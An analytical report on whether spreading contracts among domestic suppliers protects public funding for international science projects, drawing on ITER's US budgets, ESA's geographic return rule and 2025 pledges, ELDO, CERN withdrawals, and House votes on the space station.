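There is little public evidence that lobbying by contractors helped US funding for ITER survive. In its passages on ITER in 2016 and 2017, the House committee justified the money by the project's scientific importance and did not mention suppliers. The best-documented case of a contractor speaking up is a General Atomics vice president's testimony to Congress in 2023, long after the funding was in danger. National laboratories are not allowed to use federal money to lobby, so they make their case by providing information, such as US ITER's lists of suppliers in each state. Contractors may still have lobbied in private meetings, which leave few records, and the committee may have had jobs in mind even though it wrote about science.

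The home states of the House chairmen don't settle the matter either. Mike Simpson, who chaired the subcommittee during these years, came from Idaho, which had no role in managing the American contribution. His support fits badly with the idea that legislators defend projects that employ their constituents. But Rodney Frelinghuysen, who chaired the full committee in 2017 and 2018, came from New Jersey, home to Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, one of Oak Ridge's two partners on ITER.

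Several factors that didn't depend on having suppliers in 44 states also helped ITER keep its US funding. Administrations of both parties kept asking for at least some money, and legal obligations made an early exit awkward. House and Senate negotiators also usually split the difference between their bills, as Kramer notes, so the House could preserve some funding by refusing to go to zero.

The recovery after 2017 is even harder to attribute to the contracts, because they had been in place all along. The budget did change. Legal caps limited federal spending when the Senate wrote its 2018 bill. Congress raised them in February 2018, and the department's Office of Science, which pays for ITER, received 16% more than the year before. ITER got $122 million, almost twice the request, and Oak Ridge's own projects also got their increases. The Senate committee included money for ITER in its next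 bill. In December 2018 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended staying in the project, and by 2020 the contribution had reached $242 million.

This sequence supports the idea that when total funding is fixed, supporters of other research programmes come to oppose a project. When the caps rose, Alexander no longer had to choose between ITER and the neutron source. ITER's new management in 2015 probably also helped, since Feinstein's strongest complaints had been about the previous management.

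### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

ITER's funding came under threat again in 2025, this time from the White House, which requested $77.5 million for 2026, less than half of the $200 million Congress had provided for 2025. Zhang (2025) reported in *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding* that the Trump administration wanted to reassess ITER's place in American fusion policy. The House committee proposed an increase, and the final law, signed in January 2026, provided $170.7 million.

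The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* divides US funding for ITER into money for American-built parts and cash for the ITER Organization in France.

| Budget year | American-built parts ($ million) | Cash for the ITER Organization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 144.0 | 56.0 | 200.0 |
| 2026 | 170.7 | 0 | 170.7 |
| 2027 (request) | 77.5 | 0 | 77.5 |

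Total American funding fell by 15% in 2026, but funding for American parts rose by almost a fifth, so the cash for the ITER Organization in France was cut by more than the total fell. This would be expected if domestic work protects its own funding better than it protects the project. The department still expects to need another $703 million for cash payments, more than half of the American cash total of $1.3 billion. The ITER Organization uses members' cash for staff and for assembling the reactor, so when a member sends parts without cash, the other members have to pay for assembling them, at least for a time.

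The 2027 request would also reduce the work done in the United States. The administration asked for $77.5 million, the same as a year earlier, all for hardware the department considers highest priority. The White House called ITER "overbudget" and proposed spending the savings on domestic fusion technologies, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). Partnerships with private companies would receive $135 million, up from $71 million in 2025.

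In 2017, ITER competed for money mostly with physicists who wanted neutrons and X-rays. Some of its rivals are now fusion companies, which would gain from the 2027 request. They hire the same engineers as ITER and buy from some of the same suppliers, so those suppliers would have little reason to protest.

The House committee nevertheless rejected the cut in May 2026 and recommended slightly more than the year before (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development*, 2026). Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee, whose district includes Oak Ridge, now chairs the energy and water subcommittee. During the committee's debate, Andrew Clyde of Georgia proposed an amendment to cut the Office of Science by $1.86 billion, to the level the president had requested. The committee rejected it after Fleischmann strongly opposed it, according to the American Public Power Association.

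Fleischmann had the laboratory in his district and real power over the bill, so he is the sort of defender the theory predicts. But he would have had to fight Clyde's amendment even if ITER did not exist, because it threatened everything the Office of Science pays for at Oak Ridge, including the supercomputers and the neutron source. This weakens his case as evidence that the contracts protected ITER. The committee also decided by voice vote, so there is no record to show whether members with ITER suppliers in their districts voted differently from the rest.

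Fleischmann and Alexander represented the same laboratory but took different positions on ITER, perhaps largely because they faced different choices. Alexander could move ITER's money to projects he preferred. Fleischmann faced an administration that wanted to cut the whole office by 13%, and he could defend ITER along with many other programmes.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own energy and water bill on 12 November. Congress has until 11 December to agree on funding, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

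### Russia kept delivering

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested ITER in a different way, because most of the pressure to end the cooperation came from outside Russia. Russian industry had plenty to lose, since its factories were making magnets, microwave tubes and electrical equipment under hundreds of contracts. It is almost impossible to establish what these suppliers asked of their government, because the customer, the supplier and the government are largely the same people. The state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, runs Russia's Domestic Agency and owns several of the main manufacturers.

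Russia's government kept sending parts. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (July 2022) reported that Russian electrical equipment was still arriving overland and that workers in St Petersburg were packing a ring-shaped magnet, about ten metres wide, for the top of the reactor. An official at Fusion for Energy expected sanctions on shipping to delay the project, while ITER's spokesman reported "remarkably little effect". The magnet reached France in February 2023. Russia's cash payments also stayed roughly in line with those of India and South Korea.

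Domestic suppliers may have encouraged Russia to stay in ITER, but it had other reasons to do so. ITER was one of the few large Western-based projects that still accepted Russia as an equal, and Russia would still have owed its share of the construction cost if it had left. Staying also gave Russian engineers access to the whole reactor's design for one-eleventh of the cost.

The in-kind system probably influenced the other members more than it influenced Russia. EU sanctions explicitly exempted ITER, while CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, chose to let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in 2024. The difference is partly legal, because CERN could decline to renew its agreement and ITER has no way to expel a member. But Europe was also waiting for a magnet that only the Russians had built, and a replacement would have taken years. A member that contributes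 parts nobody else makes is hard to remove, whatever its own voters and companies think of the project.

### Britain left and Switzerland was shut out

The United Kingdom had belonged to ITER only through Euratom, and it lost that route when it left the EU. By then, British companies had a good deal of ITER business. The engineering firm Atkins was part of the consortium that designed ITER's buildings and supervised their construction, and other companies had won work on the robots that will maintain the reactor. Britain also hosted JET, then the world's largest working fusion experiment, which was paid for largely by Europe. These contracts and JET had little influence on a referendum about the EU as a whole, and the fusion industry was far too small to change the terms of the exit.

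The trade agreement of December 2020 provided for Britain to rejoin the Euratom research programme and Fusion for Energy, but a dispute over Northern Ireland held this up for more than two years. When the two sides reached an agreement in September 2023, Britain joined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, but declined to rejoin Euratom's. The government instead promised up to £650 million for a national fusion programme until 2027, and said the British fusion sector preferred this.

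That is the government's account of what industry wanted, and it is believable, though some firms that had worked on ITER may have disagreed. British companies had been unable to compete for most new ITER work since the start of 2021, and the government judged that they had been away too long to catch up. Meanwhile, a group of private fusion companies had grown up around JET, and the government was planning a prototype power station in Nottinghamshire. For these firms, money spent at home was worth more than the right to bid for ITER contracts. A gap of less than three years, together with an attractive alternative, was enough to shift industry's support from ITER to a national programme.

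Switzerland also took part through Europe's share, as a member of Fusion for Energy from 2007. Its industrial stake was modest, but a laboratory at Villigen tested samples of the superconducting cable that ITER's members were making, and physicists in Lausanne tested microwave tubes. In May 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a general treaty with the EU, mainly over wages and the rights of EU citizens. The EU then declined to admit Switzerland to its new research programmes, and the country lost its place in ITER too.

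Swiss universities and research bodies campaigned hard to get back into the European programmes. Most of them mainly wanted access to Horizon Europe, and ITER was a small part of the package. They persuaded their government, which paid for substitute grants at home and kept asking the EU for readmission. This made little difference because the decision belonged to the EU, which did not depend on Swiss votes and wanted progress on the wider relationship first. In November 2025 the two sides signed an agreement that reopened the research programmes and provided a way back into ITER.

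## How does the European Space Agency guarantee industrial return, and has it kept members paying?

ITER assigns each member particular parts, so a government knows from the start what its industry will make. ESA members mostly contribute money, and a finance ministry might reasonably worry that its money will go to another country's firms. ESA's founders therefore wrote a target into the 1975 convention, called geographic return, that each country's share of the contracts should match its share of the contributions. Fusion for Energy makes no such promise. ESA's fifty-year record is evidence of whether such a promise keeps countries paying.

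### The rule in Annex V

JAXA's *Annex V*, a copy of the rule on the Japanese space agency's website, defines a return coefficient for each country:

return coefficient = share of the value of all contracts ÷ share of all contributions

A coefficient of 1 means exact balance. Below 1, a country's firms are getting less than its payments would justify.

Before calculating each country's return, ESA multiplies the value of each contract by a weighting factor that reflects its technological interest. ESA's Council sets the factors, and a large contract can have more than one. Without weighting, ESA could give one country the satellite design and another the concrete, and still count their returns as balanced. ITER's members had a similar worry about missing out on advanced work, which is partly why six of them made the same superconducting cable.

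ESA computes the coefficients every quarter, as running totals, and reviews them formally every three years. The annex set a lower limit of 0.8 for the first three-year period. The Council may choose a different limit for later periods, but not one below 0.8.

If a country is below the limit at a formal review, the director general must propose ways to correct this within a year, while following ESA's normal rules for awarding contracts. ESA can, for instance, invite bids only from companies in certain countries. If the country is still below the limit after that year, the director general must make new proposals that put correcting the imbalance ahead of the normal rules. ESA may then have to choose a supplier for its location, even though another company would have won an ordinary competition.

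ESA also has to make sure that work counted for a country is done there. Otherwise, a large group could win a small country's share of contracts through a local office and do the work at its main factory in another country. ESA therefore audits companies' nationality, especially that of subsidiaries and of firms in countries with low industrial return.

### What a shortfall means in euros

Suppose a state pays 5% of ESA's contributions and its firms receive 4.2% of the weighted contracts. The state's coefficient is 4.2 ÷ 5, or 0.84. If the contracts total €4 billion, its firms have €168 million, compared with €200 million at exact balance. ESA's obligation to the state depends on the limit in force.

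| Lower limit | Contracts the state should have (€ million) | Extra work ESA must find (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 160 | none |
| 0.90 | 180 | 12 |
| 0.96 | 192 | 24 |
| 0.98 | 196 | 28 |
| 1.00 | 200 | 32 |

Under the original limit of 0.8, this state would have no claim, although its industry is €32 million short of balance. A limit of 0.98 entitles it to another €28 million.

The table assumes that ESA moves work from other countries' firms. If ESA places new orders instead, the total also grows, so the state needs about €29.4 million to reach 0.98. Weighting has a larger effect. If the only work available had a weighting factor of one half (an invented figure), ESA would have to place €56 million of it.

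A coefficient of 1 also doesn't mean that a country gets all its money back. The formula compares shares, so it doesn't count what ESA spends on its own staff and sites. If ESA collected €5 billion and placed €4 billion in contracts, the state in the example would pay €250 million and, with a coefficient of 1, receive €200 million, or 80% of what it paid.

### How the guarantee grew

The Council later raised the limit from 0.8, and by the end of 1996 it stood at 0.96. Sweden, Switzerland and Finland were below it. ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997) put the combined Swedish and Swiss shortfall at 33 million ECU, the euro's predecessor. Ministers ordered special measures to bring both countries up to 0.96. Countries whose firms had received more than 10 million ECU above their due had to cover the cost, each in proportion to its surplus.

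This was a small sum for a space agency, but it meant that a government could bring a complaint about contracts and the countries that had done best would pay to settle it. Sweden and Switzerland both stayed in the agency.

For mandatory activities, which every member must fund, the same resolution guaranteed each country a coefficient of at least 0.9 at every three-year review. ESA would make up any deficit over the next three years. In new optional development programmes, a country would get at least 80% of the work its pledge implied. ESA would then raise or lower the country's payment, to between 80% and 120% of the original pledge, to match the work its firms had won.

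ESA tells prospective bidders that it still computes a return for each programme and sets a minimum for each category. It does not allow a surplus in one programme to make up for a shortfall in another. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example of a target for the overall coefficient. Actual results seem a little lower. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts them between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years.

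Governments strengthened the guarantee in 1997 and backed it again in December 2024, while industry and government critics were blaming it for delays and high costs. This is good evidence that ministers want contracts for their money, but weaker evidence that the contracts would stop them from cutting their contributions.

### Paying for your own rocket

Mandatory activities, mainly the science programme, account for about 20% of what members pay, and each member's share of that part depends on the size of its economy. The other 80% goes to optional programmes, where a government can decide how much to pledge based on what ESA proposes to build and which domestic firms would get the work.

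Italy did this with Vega, a small rocket that an Italian company leads. Italy paid for 70% of it and Italian firms won the largest contracts, according to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*. Britain stayed out of Ariane, the larger rocket that France championed. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *The Space Economy (UK Engagement with Space Committee Report)* (2026), a member of the House of Lords recalled working in the trade department's space branch in 1981, when it made that decision and chose to fund communications and Earth observation satellites instead. He thought Britain had earned far more from these than France had from Ariane. He was defending a policy he had worked on, but members typically reason this way when they choose what to fund.

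The 2025 European Launcher Challenge shows the pattern most clearly. ESA asked governments to fund five new commercial rockets and let them choose which one their money would support. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists the pledges.

| Rocket | Home of the company | Pledges assigned to it (€ million) | Share from the home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | Germany | 205.7 | 86% |
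| RFA One | Germany | 190.5 | 95% |
| Maia | France | 184.2 | 97% |
| Miura | Spain | 169.1 | over 99% |
| Prime | United Kingdom | 34.9 | 62% |

About 93% of the money governments assigned to a particular rocket came from the country where its maker is based. Most of the rest came from countries with some other stake. Norway, for example, gave €25 million to Spectrum, which flies from a Norwegian launch site. Governments did this even though ESA had promised to exempt the competition from the usual limits on geographic return. Choosing what to fund may therefore matter more to them than the coefficient.

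Members pledged about €900 million to the Launcher Challenge for five national rockets, twice what ESA had expected. At the same meeting, ESA sought €3.77 billion for exploration in low Earth orbit, on the Moon and on Mars, and members pledged €2.98 billion, more than a fifth less than it requested. Exploration also has contractors, and it depends on American plans that were changing at the time, so the shortfall has more than one possible cause.

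Unlike in-kind contributions at ITER, ESA's optional programmes can produce strong defenders for the projects each country favours and very few for the rest. A French rocket company, for example, has good reason to defend France's payment for Maia but has no stake in the Moon lander.

### The 2025 pledges

Ministers from ESA's member states meet about every three years to pledge money. In Bremen in November 2025 they pledged €22.1 billion, up from €16.9 billion in 2022. The final count was €22.3 billion, an increase of 31%, or 17% after inflation, according to ESA (2025).

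Germany's pledge rose from €3.47 billion to just over €5 billion, and Spain, Poland, Denmark and Austria also promised much more. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* reports that Britain's pledge fell from €1.878 billion to €1.706 billion, and its share of the total from 11.2% to 7.7%. Spain overtook Britain to become the fourth-largest contributor.

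Britain cut its pledge by 9% in cash terms. ESA's two growth figures imply prices had risen by about 12% since 2022, so the real cut was closer to 19%. To keep its old share, Britain would have had to pledge almost €2.5 billion, about €770 million more than it did.

The countries with the most ESA contracts also contribute the most, but this does not show that geographic return keeps members paying, because the rule ties contracts to contributions. German firms will receive more work after 2025 because Germany pledged more, and British firms will receive less because Britain pledged less. Germany may also have raised its pledge for other reasons, since European governments were spending heavily on security and ESA had just introduced a programme with military as well as civil uses.

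Britain in 2025 is a better test, because money was short and its returns from ESA were good.

### Why Britain cut a programme that paid its firms well

A few months before the Bremen meeting, the UK Space Agency published an evaluation of Britain's investment in ESA, which it had commissioned from RAND Europe, a research institute, and the polling company Ipsos. *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025) reports that Britain's return coefficient had reached 0.99 by the end of 2024, after several years of work to raise it, leaving a shortfall of €41 million.

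Bryan, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) also measured how ESA contracts affected the firms that won them. Their technical annex to *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* uses staggered difference-in-differences, which compares how firms changed after winning a contract with how other firms changed over the same years.

| Effect of £1 million in ESA contracts on the average firm | Increase |
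|---|---|
| Turnover | 8.2% |
| Value added | 6.7% |
| All jobs | 3.3% |
| Research jobs | 6.1% |
| Private research spending | 6.6% |

These gains are real if the method has separated the effect of the contracts from the fact that promising firms are more likely to win them. But they fade: the effects on jobs peaked three to five years after a contract started, with little evidence of a lasting change, and the effect on research spending had disappeared after ten years. A firm's reason to defend ESA would presumably fade too, unless it kept winning work.

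The figure that ministers quoted most was a direct economic return of £7.49 for every £1 spent on ESA. It deserves some caution because the executive summary also puts the total economic impact at £7.0 billion and the total cost at £2.44 billion, which works out at £2.87 per pound. The higher figure must therefore come from a different calculation. Both figures come from comparing firms that had ESA contracts with firms that did not, so they don't show whether the same pound would do more in a British space programme, which is what a Treasury official wants to know. When the CSIL assessment of Fusion for Energy used another public investment programme as the alternative, most of the extra jobs disappeared.

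The government attributed the cut to budget pressure and national priorities. A UK Space Agency spokesperson said the fiscal environment required the agency "to sharpen the focus of our funding", according to European Spaceflight's *UK’s ESA Funding Cuts Reflect Tightened Priorities Amid Fiscal Uncertainty*. The agency had chosen programmes with security or commercial value. On the day the meeting ended, the UK Space Agency's *Growth and security at the forefront in UK funding boost* presented the smaller pledge as an increase and repeated the £7.49 figure.

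The British government raised its core civil space budget by 8% in 2025, so total spending on space was not falling. A July 2026 briefing by the House of Lords Library lists more than £500 million for national programmes alongside the money for ESA. The programmes include servicing satellites in orbit, a centre that tracks objects in space, and a Scottish spaceport. In 2023, Britain similarly chose a national fusion programme over rejoining ITER. Geographic return brings a government's money back to its own industry, minus ESA's running costs. A national programme can do this too, without the government having to agree the plans with 22 other members.

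### The satellite Britain led and then abandoned

The cuts fell hardest on Earth observation, a field in which British industry was strong. New British pledges for it dropped from £315 million in 2022 to £120 million in 2025, a larger fall than the reduction in Britain's total pledge. Launch programmes, where British companies had much less experience, received a record £162 million.

The main casualty was TRUTHS, a satellite to measure sunlight reaching the Earth and reflecting from it, accurately enough to calibrate other climate satellites. It had almost everything that should protect a project in its home country. Scientists at Britain's National Physical Laboratory conceived it in the early 2000s, and ESA signed a contract with Airbus and the instrument maker Teledyne e2v in December 2023, according to Space4Climate's *TRUTHS Mission Explainer* (2024). The UK Space Agency led the mission,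 and Airbus's British arm was the prime contractor. ESA's *A benchmark for climate data* (2021, since updated) describes the work as on course when Britain withdrew its funding at the end of 2025 and the mission stopped. Switzerland, Greece, Romania and the Czech Republic had also joined, but they could not continue without Britain, which was paying for most of it.

Britain moved its TRUTHS money to other ESA programmes. The subscription tables show that it withdrew €77.8 million at 2019 prices and put nearly all of it into FutureEO, ESA's research programme for Earth observation. Britain pledged €90 million to FutureEO, of which €83.5 million came from TRUTHS.

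Geographic return made this switch from TRUTHS to FutureEO easier. British industry as a whole could expect about the same amount of work from either, because ESA guarantees work according to how much a country contributes, whichever satellite it builds. Airbus lost a mission, but it was also building Vigil, a British-led satellite to warn of solar storms, and the Rosalind Franklin Mars rover, and Britain kept funding both. That gave Airbus good reason not to quarrel with the ministry over one cancelled satellite. The laboratory that had worked on the idea for TRUTHS for twenty years had no equivalent mission to move to.

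Industry had asked for more before the meeting. UKspace (2025), the space companies' trade association, said it had deliberately put forward ambitious proposals for every ESA programme. Afterwards it welcomed the £1.7 billion without mentioning that the pledge had shrunk, and said it looked forward to hearing about the national programme. The chair of its ESA committee, who works for Airbus, said the investment would sustain valuable jobs. ADS (2025), the trade body for the wider aerospace industry, called the result positive given the state of the budget. Companies may have complained in private, but in public they seemed careful not to criticise their main customer, which had given them less than they wanted and still had other contracts to award.

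A minister told Parliament in November 2025 that British firms and universities had won €2.05 billion of ESA contracts since 2020 (Parallel Parliament, *European Space Agency*, 2025). He counted more than 69,000 contracts, an average of about €30,000 each. As with ITER's American suppliers, the total combines the work of a few large contractors with many orders too small for any manager to fight over.

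Parliament had little part in the decision. When the Lords debated space policy in July 2026, the former trade department official questioned why Earth observation was no longer a priority. The chair of SaxaVord spaceport in Shetland, who is also a peer, asked whether companies with government backing would be encouraged to launch there. Another peer, who also declared an interest, wanted the government to finish a second Scottish spaceport. Some British legislators therefore have a stake in space, but the most specific requests were for spending in Scotland, and the Lords do not control the budget.

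Britain is only one case, but its share fell by more than any other member's despite a return coefficient of 0.99. The coefficient may have helped preserve the £1.7 billion that remained, because a government short of money might have cut its ESA funding further if its firms had been getting a poor return.

### Why nobody has left

No country has left ESA, and membership has grown from ten founding states to 23. Several other features of ESA would produce the same result, so this record is weaker evidence that geographic return keeps members in than it seems.

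The most important reason members stay is that governments rarely need to leave. Four-fifths of the money is in optional programmes, so a member can cut most of what it pays and keep its vote, its access to the science programme and its right to join other programmes later. Britain negotiated its reduction in two days and remained a member in good standing. A similar cut would have caused a crisis at ITER, where shares are fixed.

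Membership is also cheap. ESA's *Space Benefits for Earth* puts the annual cost at €15 per citizen, compared with nearly €220 in public space spending per citizen in the United States. Most members also have no realistic alternative. Ireland or Portugal could not send a probe to Jupiter alone, and a small national space programme would struggle to offer engineers comparable work. British companies told the evaluators that a successful ESA contract was indispensable for winning later investment and orders, so they have reason to want their country in ESA even if its coefficient is somewhat below 1.

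Canada provides slightly better evidence for the rule. It is not a member and takes part under an agreement that both sides must periodically renew, so it has to decide each time whether to continue. The 1997 resolution required the director general to seek as fair a return for Canada as for members, and made further efforts part of the next renewal talks, so return was evidently discussed when Canada considered staying. Canada has renewed ever since, and it substantially increased its contribution in 2025. But it also gets access to European missions and a partner other than NASA, so contracts alone can't explain these decisions.

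Since exits from ESA don't exist, the closest comparisons come from two other European organisations. Countries did leave these, or tried to.

### Britain and the rocket it had started

In 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a nuclear missile on which it had already spent heavily, and then proposed using it as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. France would build the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellites. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) began work in the early 1960s, with Britain paying almost 39% of the cost.

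By 1966 the rocket's estimated cost had more than doubled. The British government doubted that it would ever compete with American rockets and threatened to pull out. The other members cut Britain's share to 27% to keep it in. In April 1968, a few months after a currency crisis and a round of spending cuts, Britain announced that it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments. It took no part in ELDO's later plans, and the organisation abandoned the rocket in 1973.

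British industry had one of the best positions in the project. Hawker Siddeley built the first stage, Blue Streak, and Rolls-Royce built its engines. Aerospace companies also campaigned for a European launcher through an association called Eurospace. Three things probably weakened the British companies' influence. First, Blue Streak was largely finished and worked well while the other stages kept failing, which meant that much of the extra money would have gone to continental firms. Second, both companies had far larger interests in aircraft, including Concorde. Third, ELDO still needed Blue Streak and flew it until the last launch in November 1971, so the government could stop supporting the programme without immediately ending the suppliers' work.

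Scientists did little to defend ELDO. European researchers had a separate organisation for building satellites, ESRO, which could buy launches from the United States. Britain stayed in ESRO, and British scientists had little need for a European rocket. When ESA replaced both organisations in 1975, it made the science programme compulsory for members and the rocket programmes optional. Under that arrangement, Britain could have withdrawn from the launcher programme and remained a member.

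### Spain and Austria at CERN

The physics laboratory CERN has a different mix of supporters. Members pay in proportion to national income, and CERN does not guarantee them contracts in return. A country mainly gets access to the laboratory for its physicists.

Spain joined CERN in 1961 and left in 1969. Francisco Franco's government was short of money for research and expected its bills to rise because CERN was planning a much larger accelerator. Few scientists or companies in Spain were in a position to object. The country had few particle physicists, because it had put little money into the university groups that would have used the laboratory, and Spanish companies sold CERN very little.

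Some Spanish physicists kept working on CERN experiments through foreign institutes and pressed Spain to rejoin. It did so in 1983, when a new democratic government was modernising research and negotiating entry to the European Community. This time Spain set up a national programme to fund particle physics groups, which gave the physicists a reason to defend membership later. Science policy and the wish to join European institutions appear to have mattered much more than the orders companies could hope for.

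Austria came close to leaving in May 2009, when its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would withdraw after fifty years as a member. The fee was about €20 million a year, which he said took up 70% of Austria's budget for international research organisations. He wanted to spend the money on a range of other European projects. A few years later, ITER's opponents in the US Senate also argued that its funding took money from other projects within a fixed budget.

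Physicists responded within days. Researchers in Vienna had helped build detectors for the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start producing results. They collected tens of thousands of signatures, and scientists abroad joined them. Eleven days after the announcement, Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled his minister and Austria remained a member.

Industry played only a small part in the public argument. The province of Lower Austria had a practical interest because it was planning a cancer treatment centre that relied on CERN's accelerator expertise, but the campaign was mainly about research. Most of the benefit to the campaigners was still to come, whereas Blue Streak's builders had already done most of their work when Britain lost interest in ELDO. Austria's decision was also easier to reverse. Hahn belonged to the other party in the governing coalition, so Faymann could overrule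 him without abandoning a policy of his own, and €20 million was not a large sum for a chancellor to find.

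## Did contracts spread across districts save the space station?

The full House recorded how each member voted on the space station, whereas the House committee that defended ITER's budget in 2026 used a voice vote. Between 1991 and 1994, the House voted at least five times on whether to keep funding the station, and once came within one vote of ending it. Critics attributed the station's support to contracts. Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, called it "the biggest pork barrel ever sent into space", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote*.

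### How NASA and its partners divided the work

NASA split the American part of the station into four packages in 1987. A different NASA centre managed each one, as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Names Space Station Contractors* reported.

| NASA centre in charge | Main contractor | Work | Initial value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Texas | McDonnell Douglas | Framework, propulsion, navigation, airlocks | 1,900 |
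| Lewis, Ohio | Rocketdyne | Electrical power | 1,600 |
| Goddard, Maryland | General Electric | Satellite servicing and robotics | 800 |
| Marshall, Alabama | Boeing | Modules | 750 |

With options, the four contracts could last ten years and be worth $6.5 billion. NASA promised 12,000 jobs "spread all over the United States", but its breakdown put most of them in California, Texas, Alabama and Pennsylvania. The main contractors and the large subcontractors they named were in only nine states.

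Europe, Japan and Canada paid for their own hardware. Under the 1998 agreement, the partners try to barter rather than send each other money. For example, NASA launched Europe's Columbus laboratory on the space shuttle, and in return Europe supplied two connecting modules, which the Italian company Alenia built in Turin. Europe has covered its 8.3% share of the common running costs with cargo flights, and later with service modules for Orion, NASA's newer crew capsule.

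Barter gave European firms a stake in the station, much as in-kind contributions give members' firms a stake in ITER. It didn't help American districts, because the modules built in Turin were work that American factories didn't get. If the partners helped the station in Congress, they did it by saving the United States money or by making withdrawal embarrassing.

### Did most districts have a contract?

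David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, told the House in 1992 that the station was popular because NASA had put contracts in a majority of congressional districts. The Los Angeles Times article that reported his remark, *THE HOUSE*, included no figures to support it.

Obey could easily have been right. NASA bought something from every state during the 1980s, and in California alone about sixty smaller companies worked on the station. But an analysis in *Space Power Volume 11 Number 1 1992* (1992) found that California, Texas, Florida, Maryland and Alabama received 70% of NASA's procurement spending in 1987. It also argued that many other states benefited once suppliers' own purchases were counted. The procurement figures cover all of NASA's work, not just the station.

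Station contracts brought little money and few jobs to the average New York district. On the day of a vote in June 1993, NASA told Charles Schumer's office that station contracts worth $19.38 million supported 153 jobs in the state. New York had 31 House seats, so this averaged about $625,000 and five jobs per district.

Schumer read the figures out during the debate as a reason to vote no. He calculated that each job cost taxpayers $126,666 and called the station a boondoggle, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993). Publicity had helped the B-2 bomber, but NASA had only 153 jobs to advertise in New York and might have done better not to publicize them.

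### The votes

| Vote | To keep the station | To end it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 240 | 173 | 67 |
| 1992 | 237 | 181 | 56 |
| 23 June 1993 | 216 | 215 | 1 |
| 28 June 1993 | 220 | 196 | 24 |
| 29 June 1994 | 278 | 155 | 123 |

In 1991 an appropriations subcommittee voted to end the station. Bill Lowery, a Republican from San Diego, and Jim Chapman, a Democrat from Texas, proposed restoring the money. They came from the states that stood to lose most from cancellation. Their two delegations supplied 56 votes, more than a quarter of the number needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Fought to Save Space Station*. Richard Gephardt, the Democratic majority leader, whose home city of St Louis was where McDonnell Douglas had its headquarters, helped the Republican president count votes.

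These are the defenders the theory predicts, but the station would have won the 1991 vote by 184 to at most 173 even if their states, California and Texas, had not voted.

Opponents could also use local spending to win votes. Members of the Appropriations Committee warned colleagues that voting for the station could endanger those colleagues' pet projects. The station also competed for money with housing, veterans' medical care and the National Science Foundation, which were in the same spending bill.

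By June 1993 the House had 114 new members, many of whom had campaigned on cutting the deficit. The delegations from Texas, Florida and Alabama still supported the station almost unanimously, but California's members voted 33 to keep it and 18 to end it, even though their state had the most contracts. Two of the three remaining main contractors were in California, with station contracts worth more than $6 billion, and more than 4,000 Californians worked on the project. The state's Republicans supported the station by 18 to 3, while its Democrats split 15 to 15. Anthony Beilenson, who said many of his constituents worked on the station, voted against it because he did not think it was a wise use of taxes.

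AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) lists every House member who voted to end the station that year. None came from Texas, Florida or Alabama, and only 11 came from California. New York's members voted 16 to 14 against the station.

The four states can then be separated from the rest of the House. The 1993 figures are approximate because "nearly unanimous" could still allow for a few dissenters.

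| Vote | Texas, Florida, Alabama and California (keep–end) | Everyone else (keep–end) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1993 | about 90–20 | about 125–195 |
| 29 June 1994 | 101–11 | 177–144 |

In June 1993 members from these four states saved the station, which lost by around 70 votes among the rest of the House. This is probably the best evidence that local work mattered, though some of the support came from loyalty to NASA's own centres in Houston, Huntsville and Cape Canaveral and would have existed without private contracts. Members from Texas may also have liked spaceflight more than members from Wisconsin did, regardless of local work.

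A year later, the station would have won the vote even without the four states. Most of the added support came from places where few people worked on the station. NASA had not suddenly given those places contracts, so something else must have changed their members' minds.

### What else changed between 1993 and 1994

The participants preferred to credit the station's survival to intense White House lobbying. In 1991 Vice President Dan Quayle called members of Congress from Bonn, Warsaw and Prague, and the administration asked Japanese and European officials to argue for the station. In 1993, when the station survived by one vote, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, made more than 100 calls in 36 hours to wavering members, and Vice President Al Gore went to the Capitol.

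Goldin also credited lobbying for the better result five days later, when Gore invited more than two dozen first-term Democrats to the White House (Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs Smaller Space Station*). But the station gained only four supporters between the two votes, while the opposition shrank by 19. AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) mentions absences during an unusual Monday session, so the margin may have improved partly because some opponents hadn't returned from the weekend.

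Party loyalty explains even less. Bill Clinton endorsed the station, but his own party voted against it by 153 to 104 on 23 June 1993. By 1994 the number of Democratic opponents had fallen by a quarter, to 114. The number of Republican opponents, who had no party loyalty to Clinton, had fallen by a third, from 61 to 40.

Cutting the station's cost helped save it, but not immediately. Clinton had ordered a redesign that reduced planned spending over five years from $14.4 billion to about $10.5 billion. In June 1993, the House gave this cheaper version fewer votes than the more expensive one had received in 1992. Ending the project also wouldn't have saved much at first, because the opponents' amendment left $1.2 billion of the $2.1 billion planned for the next year to pay for shutting it down.

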